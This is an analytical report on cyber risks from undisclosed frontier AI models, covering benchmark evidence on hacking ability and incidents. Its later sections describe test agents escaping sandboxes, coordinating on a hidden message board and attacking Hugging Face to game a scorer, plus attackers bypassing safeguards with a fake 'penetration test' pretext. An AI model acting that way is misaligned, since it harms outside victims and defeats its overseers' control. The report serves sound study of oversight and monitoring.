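# Cybersecurity risks from undisclosed frontier AI models, and how governments should prepare

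## What is an undisclosed AI model, and who might have one?

An undisclosed AI model is one that somebody can already use, but whose existence or full abilities are unknown to the public. Such models became a public concern in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic trained a model that was unusually good at breaking into computers and decided not to release it to everyone. This report is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

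An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission, and without the filters that the developer puts between the model and its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs, so anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models.

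An invented example shows what the main security terms mean. Suppose a clinic lets patients read their test results online. Each patient has a number, and the page shows the record for whatever number appears in the web address. The site asks for a password but doesn't check that the number belongs to the person who logged in. That omission is a vulnerability, or flaw. It is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix it knows about it. The US standards agency NIST similarly defines a zero-day attack as one that uses a previously unknown vulnerability. Now a stranger registers as a patient and writes an exploit, in this case a short program that counts upward through the numbers and saves every record. When the software's maker learns of the problem, it releases a patch, a new version with the missing check. Clinics that put off installing the patch stay exposed, and they are arguably worse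 off than before, since anyone can compare the two versions and see what changed.

The research group Epoch AI points out that finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and that an attacker needs both. The exploit is trivial in the clinic's case, but for a modern web browser, writing the exploit can be much harder than finding the flaw.

### From training to release

A new frontier model usually stays inside the company for some time before outsiders can use it. Developers save copies at various points during training, and some of those copies have no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version of this kind, which the company used in some of its tests. Once a version looks good enough, employees start working with it. This internal use overlaps with testing. Some outside testers or customers may then get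 early access before any general release, which may not happen.

The time a model spends in internal use before release varies, and outsiders often cannot tell how long it was. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. They think these periods have since shortened, and cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. But that figure only covers how long an outside evaluator had the model, so OpenAI's own staff may have had it for much longer.

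Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. On April 7 Anthropic announced the model, gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, and said there would be no general release. Anthropic says its safety policy did not require that decision. In June the company released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Filters detect hacking-related requests and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

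Mythos Preview also shows how the terms differ. It has always been *unreleased*, because the general public has never been able to use it. Until late March it was also *undisclosed*. From then until April 7 it was neither clearly undisclosed nor restricted, because people knew its name and knew that Anthropic thought it dangerous, but had little idea what it could do. Since April 7 it has been *restricted*, meaning that it has been announced but only chosen users can use it.

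### How the public found out

On March 26, 2026, *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan revealed that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about its Mythos model publicly accessible. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. In the draft, Anthropic also predicted a wave of models whose ability to exploit flaws would outpace the efforts of defenders, and planned to give defenders early access as a head start. Anthropic confirmed that it was developing a "general purpose model" with advances in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity, and that a small group of customers was already trying it, which means they had access to the model before the public knew about it.

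The leak happened because the system behind Anthropic's website made uploaded files public by default, and nobody had changed the setting. Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files were accessible, including an image about an employee's parental leave. Anthropic blamed human error and said the lapse had not affected its AI systems or customer data. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak probably brought an announcement forward by a couple of weeks rather than exposing something Anthropic meant to hide permanently.

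A second disclosure came three days later, when Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. The article is sensational in places, and its forecast rests on unnamed AI and government officials. The warnings are better supported, since Anthropic later wrote publicly about briefing the government. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported on April 10 that the warnings dated back at least a month. If so, some officials knew about Mythos before the leak. *Fortune* also quoted Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who was struck by how much depended on the judgment of a few private actors with no accountability to the public.

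### Why a model need not be built for hacking

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that its hacking skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the improvements that help the model patch flaws also help it exploit them. This is the developer's own account and outsiders cannot inspect the training, but it is easy to believe. In the clinic example, a programmer who reads code well enough to notice the missing check can also see what an intruder could do because it is missing.

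Some developers do train for this skill directly. Nolan notes that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it had trained specifically to identify software vulnerabilities. But a government that looked only for such projects would miss Mythos. A company could try to build a better programming assistant, produce a model that is also good at hacking, and truthfully tell a regulator that it has no hacking program. The company itself might not discover the model's hacking ability until testing. So the list of possible holders has to include anyone who can train, obtain or steal a sufficiently good general-purpose model.

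### Five kinds of holder

| Who holds the model | What outsiders can learn | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A company using it internally | What the company publishes, plus leaks and accounts from staff | Documented |
| A company sharing it with chosen partners | The model's name and some of the partners, seldom all | Documented |
| A state that builds or adapts one | Very little officially; press reports from unnamed sources | State use of a company's model reported; a secret state-built frontier model only supposed |
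| A foreign company that has announced nothing | Nothing direct; guesses from its public models | Supposed |
| A thief or criminal with a stolen or altered copy | Traces of attacks, which may not identify the model | Attacks with open-weight models reported by security firms; a stolen frontier model only supposed |

**A company may use a model internally without releasing it.** In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that it called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out on its own) and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos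 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and that another internal model, Model 1, is about as capable as the Mythos models. Anthropic had also written that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily while only certain outside customers had access to it.

Companies work with models stronger than the ones they sell, but how much stronger is harder to say. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. By November, more than two dozen unnamed sources had told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, with rapid advances in cybersecurity among other fields. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe",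 which does not deny the claims. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. That public result shows that a very strong unreleased model exists, but not how well it hacks. California and New York now require developers to report on the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues still describe outside visibility as limited.

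**A company may share a model with chosen partners.** In this case, the public knows the model exists but may not know everyone who uses it. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for Mythos Preview, included Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and about 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic had named only 12 recipients. One unnamed source said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, was among the rest. The NSA's British counterparts have said publicly that they have access through the UK's AI Security Institute.

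A state might build or adapt an undisclosed model. Intelligence agencies have reasons to keep their tools secret, so the evidence is mostly secondhand. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* relays reports that the NSA has brought Mythos into its planning for offensive operations, but says it is unclear whether anyone has used it in a live one. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* recounts an insider's claim to the *Financial Times* that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the agency adopt the model. Both articles concern a government's use of a company's model. A state could have secretly trained its own frontier model, but that remains a supposition.

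China is also suspicious of US models. In September 2026 its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

**A foreign company that has announced nothing** is the hardest holder to discuss, because outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it has a strong model. By contrast, AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Chinese security company 360 declared in June 2026 that it had developed a domestic answer to Mythos. A public claim like this gives outsiders something to test, though the firm also has a reason to exaggerate. When a company stays silent, analysts have to reason from what it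 has already published. An expert in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent placed open Chinese models a few months behind the next OpenAI and Google systems. Analysts can use that estimate to judge how capable an unannounced model might plausibly be, but it isn't evidence that any particular company has one.

**A criminal might have a stolen or altered copy.** It is easy to download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards, but harder to steal a frontier model's weights. No theft of an unreleased model's weights has become public, and Delaney and colleagues think a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one already on sale. They worry more about employees and contractors who may have access to versions without the usual filters.

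Attacks with openly available models, by contrast, are already happening. Lee (2026) reports in *Dark models*, an opinion piece on Chinese hacking, that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and other open models. Lee also describes an intrusion against Taiwan's government in early July 2026. Over four days, a tool built from two open-source frameworks ran up to eight AI agents, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli firm Dream investigated but could not determine which model the attackers had used.

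The attackers' method suggests that they were not using a secret model. They got past the model's safeguards by labeling the job an "authorized penetration test", which is a break-in that the system's owner has agreed to. They would not have needed this pretext with a copy whose safeguards had been removed.

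## How good at hacking are the models that have been held back?

Claude Mythos Preview turned known flaws into working exploits far more often than earlier models did. It is less clear whether it was also much better at finding flaws, and no public test has used it to attack a network that people were actively defending. Researchers measure these abilities with different tests, and a model can stand out on one but not on another.

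### Puzzles

The simplest test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text, so scoring takes no judgment. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its own set of challenges in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

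Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation. The model can also assume that there is something to find, which it can't assume with ordinary software. The older puzzle sets have also become too easy. Cybench, for example, has 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions, and Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview solves nearly all of them, so the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

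### Finding flaws in real code

CyberGym comes closer to real work. It gives the model descriptions of 1,507 flaws that once existed in real software and, for each one, asks for an input that makes the program crash. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model, scored 66.6%. But Epoch AI suspects that top scores on this test, too, are close to the highest achievable, partly because some descriptions are too vague to act on. The test also doesn't measure how well a model finds flaws, since the model is given a description of each one.

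Epoch AI found no public benchmark of vulnerability discovery that was still hard enough to be useful, so the evidence has to come from searches of real software. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that one of these zero-days, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, and that Mozilla had patched 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after using the model.

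Nobody planted these flaws for a test, so finding them is better evidence of hacking ability than solving puzzles. But the number found depends on how much code somebody searched and how much they spent, and it doesn't show how many an older model would have found with the same budget.

### Building exploits

The strongest evidence about Mythos Preview comes from tests in which the model has to build an exploit for a known flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on two new academic benchmarks.

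ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and many other programs. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, as would an attacker who studies a new patch before everyone has installed it, like the one in the clinic example. A program then checks which of 16 levels of control the model reached, from triggering the flaw to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did on two flaws when using its own proprietary tools.

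Lee also read some of the attempts. In one, Mythos Preview built an exploit that almost always worked, for a flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. That reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one try. Lee had once discussed the same approach with another researcher, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and other programs. Within two hours, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, against 15 for Opus 4.6. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when they include cases where the model got in through a different flaw. Many of the 898 flaws can't give an attacker full control. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% can. On that estimate, Mythos Preview succeeded on about 27% of the feasible cases.

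ExploitBench's results are more worrying than ExploitGym's because ExploitBench leaves V8's main protection on, while the standard ExploitGym runs switch off some of the protections that real systems have.

A third result looks less impressive on a close reading. Anthropic tested its models on flaws in Firefox 147, and hugobowne's *Firefox 147* summarizes the figures from the company's system card. Mythos Preview at least partly succeeded in 84% of attempts, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6. With the two easiest flaws removed, its overall success rate was similar, at 85.2%, but it ran code of its own choosing in only 4.4% of attempts. The other successes were partial, and an attacker would still have to build on them.

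Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models could both find a flaw and exploit it in a simulation. They used 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, which thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next model. But 12 is a small sample, and a few contracts holding large sums can make up most of the dollar total.

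### Attacking a simulated network

A real intrusion usually takes many steps across several machines. The AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones" to imitate one. It is a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

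It failed to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial machinery.

The simulated networks had no defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies normally use. The tests also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

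A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI identifies this version as the one Anthropic had given its partners on April 7, and the weaker one as an earlier internal version. The higher scores are therefore not evidence that Mythos improved between the tests, though the headline suggests it did. For about a month, the UK government's published results described a weaker model than the one in use.

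Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The change from 3 to 6 could be luck, although the newer version's better results on other tests make that less likely.

### Why a low score can still be dangerous

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of building a working exploit each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. It fails 95% of the time. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%. So the chance of at least one success is about 92%:

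1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 ≈ 0.92

Ten attempts would give about a 40% chance of at least one working exploit, and ninety would give a 99% chance. An attacker needs only one, and a computer can run fifty attempts automatically.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters a great deal. A 5% average success rate across 100 flaws could mean that the model has a 5% chance on each flaw. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on five and never on the other 95, so that more attempts would achieve nothing. Published averages rarely distinguish these cases. Five exploitable flaws may be enough for a criminal who will take any victim, but they may not help a spy who wants to break into one particular system.

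The arithmetic above applies much better to attacks prepared in private than to live break-ins, because failed attempts on a live network can alert the people who run it. An attacker can download a browser or an operating system, practice on a private copy, and approach the victim only once the exploit works.

Developers and testers also count attempts differently. The UK institute reports the average success rate of single attempts. Anthropic counts the best of eight attempts in its smart contract test, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts worked. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would score 5% under the first rule, about 34% under the second and about 46% under the third.

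Results also depend on how much time and money are spent on testing. The institute let models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, in each attempt on its networks. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Drew Breunig takes this result to mean that defenders will have to spend more on finding exploits than attackers spend on using them (cited in Willison, 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). In August, OpenAI found that the gap between two of its own models on ExploitBench narrowed when it allowed 600 turns, or rounds of the model acting and seeing the result, instead of the standard 300.

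ExploitGym scores show how badly these choices can distort a comparison. VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* gives OpenAI's score for the ordinary GPT-5.5 as 25.95%. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%, yet Cheng and colleagues say it beat every other model in their comparison. The two companies probably used different settings, so ranking the models by these percentages would put them in the wrong order, or at least in an order the evidence doesn't support.

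Finally, a model may fail because it refuses to try. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from frontier models, and that OpenAI was giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the permissive version scores higher on a test, this may only be because it refused fewer tasks.

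### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, the most careful synthesis of this evidence, combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the jump was real but its size is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

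The index mostly measures exploit building, and only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defense. Several of the scores come from the developers themselves, and Epoch AI could not confirm the details of one test by XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview. But the gain appears in both the academic benchmarks and Anthropic's own tests, so it is hard to attribute to one company's choice of test.

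Epoch AI was less sure about the discovery of flaws. It found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after partners began using Mythos Preview. Funding may explain part of the increase. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had its own defensive program. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search.

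The partners' own reports are also inconclusive. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but that claim also covered OpenAI's models. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws are serious. That advantage may be significant. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a few months earlier, AI-written reports of security bugs were mostly "unwanted slop". They took almost no effort to produce but a lot of a programmer's time to check. A model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, so both defenders and attackers waste less time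 on imaginary ones.

### The case that Mythos was overhyped

Anthropic sells AI models, and saying that one is too dangerous to release can be good publicity. A commentator quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* suspected the company of planting "seeds in the hype garden". The commentator also complained that outsiders could not test the model, and that the conditions under which it found the flaws and the amount of human help it had were unclear.

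This complaint was fair in early April, and it still holds for part of the evidence. Anthropic published technical details for only some of its thousands of zero-days, so outsiders can't check the total. It also ran the Mythos trials on both academic benchmarks itself, though it gave its ExploitBench results and full transcripts to the ExploitBench team, who verified them. The UK institute ran its own tests, and Mozilla had to decide which bugs were real before fixing them. Anthropic's motive is a reason to discount its own claims, but it can't explain the results that other people checked.

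A more technical objection is that Mythos Preview did little that cheaper models couldn't. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which says that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This counts against the idea that finding such flaws suddenly became possible in April 2026. But it doesn't show that a small model would have found the same flaws unaided, because recognizing an already announced flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. AISLE's claim is also about recognizing flaws, while the large gap in the benchmarks is in exploiting them.

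Skeptics think Mythos Preview was a modest advance at finding flaws, and their best evidence comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AIs had already found whatever Mythos would have found. Another possibility is that curl had few flaws left to find. The result fits the skeptics' view under either explanation.

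Some skeptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributes much of the apparent tie to tests that used the early, weaker copy of Mythos Preview and to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about a model's skill, because safeguards and criminals' choices also affect whether one happens.

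By June, more than 100 security experts and executives had signed a letter calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the US government to lift restrictions on the models, so it suited them to play down the danger, but many also used rival models in their work. *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* put the odds at 50/50. It is by Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had made an explainer video that critics thought too alarmist. The evidence on exploit building is now better than those odds suggest, but 50/50 still seems about right for discovery.

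### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

The most alarming claim about Mythos came from US Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. On June 11, 2026, he told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

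Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was describing an internal exercise in which the government tested its own defenses. Some people on social media had wrongly taken his words to mean that an AI hacked the NSA from outside. *The Economist* had helped to spread the quote, and Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, later said it would be a mistake to read it literally. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out such caveats. He was inferring this, however, and did not cite anyone who had seen the test.

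*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story on KIRO 7, gives a more limited account. An unnamed US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The official said the model identified certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

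Warner certainly made the remark, and there is decent evidence that the test took place, but nobody has publicly confirmed that Mythos got into any classified system, let alone almost all of them. It is also unknown how much access the testers gave the model at the start, or how much they helped it. Those details could greatly affect the result. In the UK institute's tests, for example, the model started inside the network. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, and a dramatic example helped his case. Even if he repeated Rudd's words exactly, a secondhand summary of a secret test is a poor measure of a model's ability.

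### The restricted models of autumn 2026

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest restricted model. Its successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better when it came out in June. On one test of complete attacks, by the security firm Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests.

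OpenAI had caught up with some of the spring results by then. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. Its researchers also used Daybreak Red, a service for approved security professionals, to find two previously unknown flaws in V8 that together could defeat one of the engine's main protections. These flaws were in current software, whereas ExploitBench uses only flaws that have already been patched.

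In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities, the top level on the company's own scale of danger. Some news coverage went further and said that the model had reached that level. OpenAI delayed the release. When the model came out in September, the company treated it as Critical and kept some of its hacking abilities from ordinary users, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

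A version of Astra for security work followed on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws and confirms they are real, while staying within limits set by the researchers using it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the main figures, all from OpenAI's own tests. The model reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. Some of that gap may be due to Sol's usual refusals rather than a lack of skill, unless OpenAI switched them off for the comparison.

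On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If about 65% of the flaws in the test are exploitable, and OpenAI ran the full set under the standard conditions, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on roughly three-quarters of the exploitable ones. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June, higher than its successor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI probably changed the test between those two results, so the three scores don't form a trend.

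The flaws the model found in Firefox are easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were worse than previously thought. Mozilla reportedly credited OpenAI in a public security notice. Only months earlier, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. That search evidently missed many others, unless newer code introduced many of the flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found.

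Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days after GPT-6 Cyber came out. Again according to the developer's own results, the model is better at finding flaws and breaks out of its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, less often (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. So the Mythos results also show roughly what Fable could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

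## Can a model do damage before it is released?

Yes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A research model that OpenAI had never planned to release did most of the damage.

An unreleased model can cause harm in four main ways. An AI agent can act outside its test environment, outsiders can gain access to a model reserved for chosen partners, an employee can misuse a model, or a foreign intelligence service can steal the weights. The first two have been documented. There is no well-known case of an insider misusing an unreleased frontier model or of a state stealing one, but both would be hard to detect from outside.

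### The Hugging Face break-in

An agent here means one running copy of a model with its own task and tools. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which are supposed to keep them off the internet and usually apart from each other. An agent that can't complete its task in the intended way may look for another way to get a good score. If it is good at hacking and the sandbox has a weakness, it can break out and attack other people's computers, even if nobody told it to.

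OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. Some of the tasks are impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had solved 198 of the tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on July 11. The agents divided up the work, with one sending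 out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that could have ruined their own task but produced information for the group.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face only to score well on a task. Within hours they had worked out the hidden text they were supposed to retrieve, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got it. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI, however, calls the search for solutions online a primary driver. Both could be right if the agents first looked for answers and later turned to the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got the text, so the attack gained them nothing.

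Hugging Face was the main victim. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Between July 13 and July 19 they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. METR's investigation ran only to July 13, so the account of that last week comes from OpenAI and its advisers, who included the security firm CrowdStrike.

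OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, but the people leading the response didn't realize what the agents had been using it for, and testing resumed. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

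Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. For at least four days, Hugging Face was responding to an attack by a model it had no reason to know existed.

METR's findings have limits. Its investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material, about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except what it notes in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 by its own estimate. It also admits to worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR's count of agents is probably about right, but its account of their motive is an interpretation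 of what they wrote.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense. METR wants independent researchers to trace the causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that this would include checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The signs that OpenAI missed in May could help the state make that case. European regulators have also been asking questions.

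Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models got into real organizations' systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how the company first paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them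 to pause the activity.

A month later, OpenAI missed that deadline by a wide margin. On September 20, a research model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports in its headline that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

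The September incident was far less serious than the one in July, but agents can do a lot in two and a half hours. In July, more than 50 agents found the message board and exchanged over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first post.

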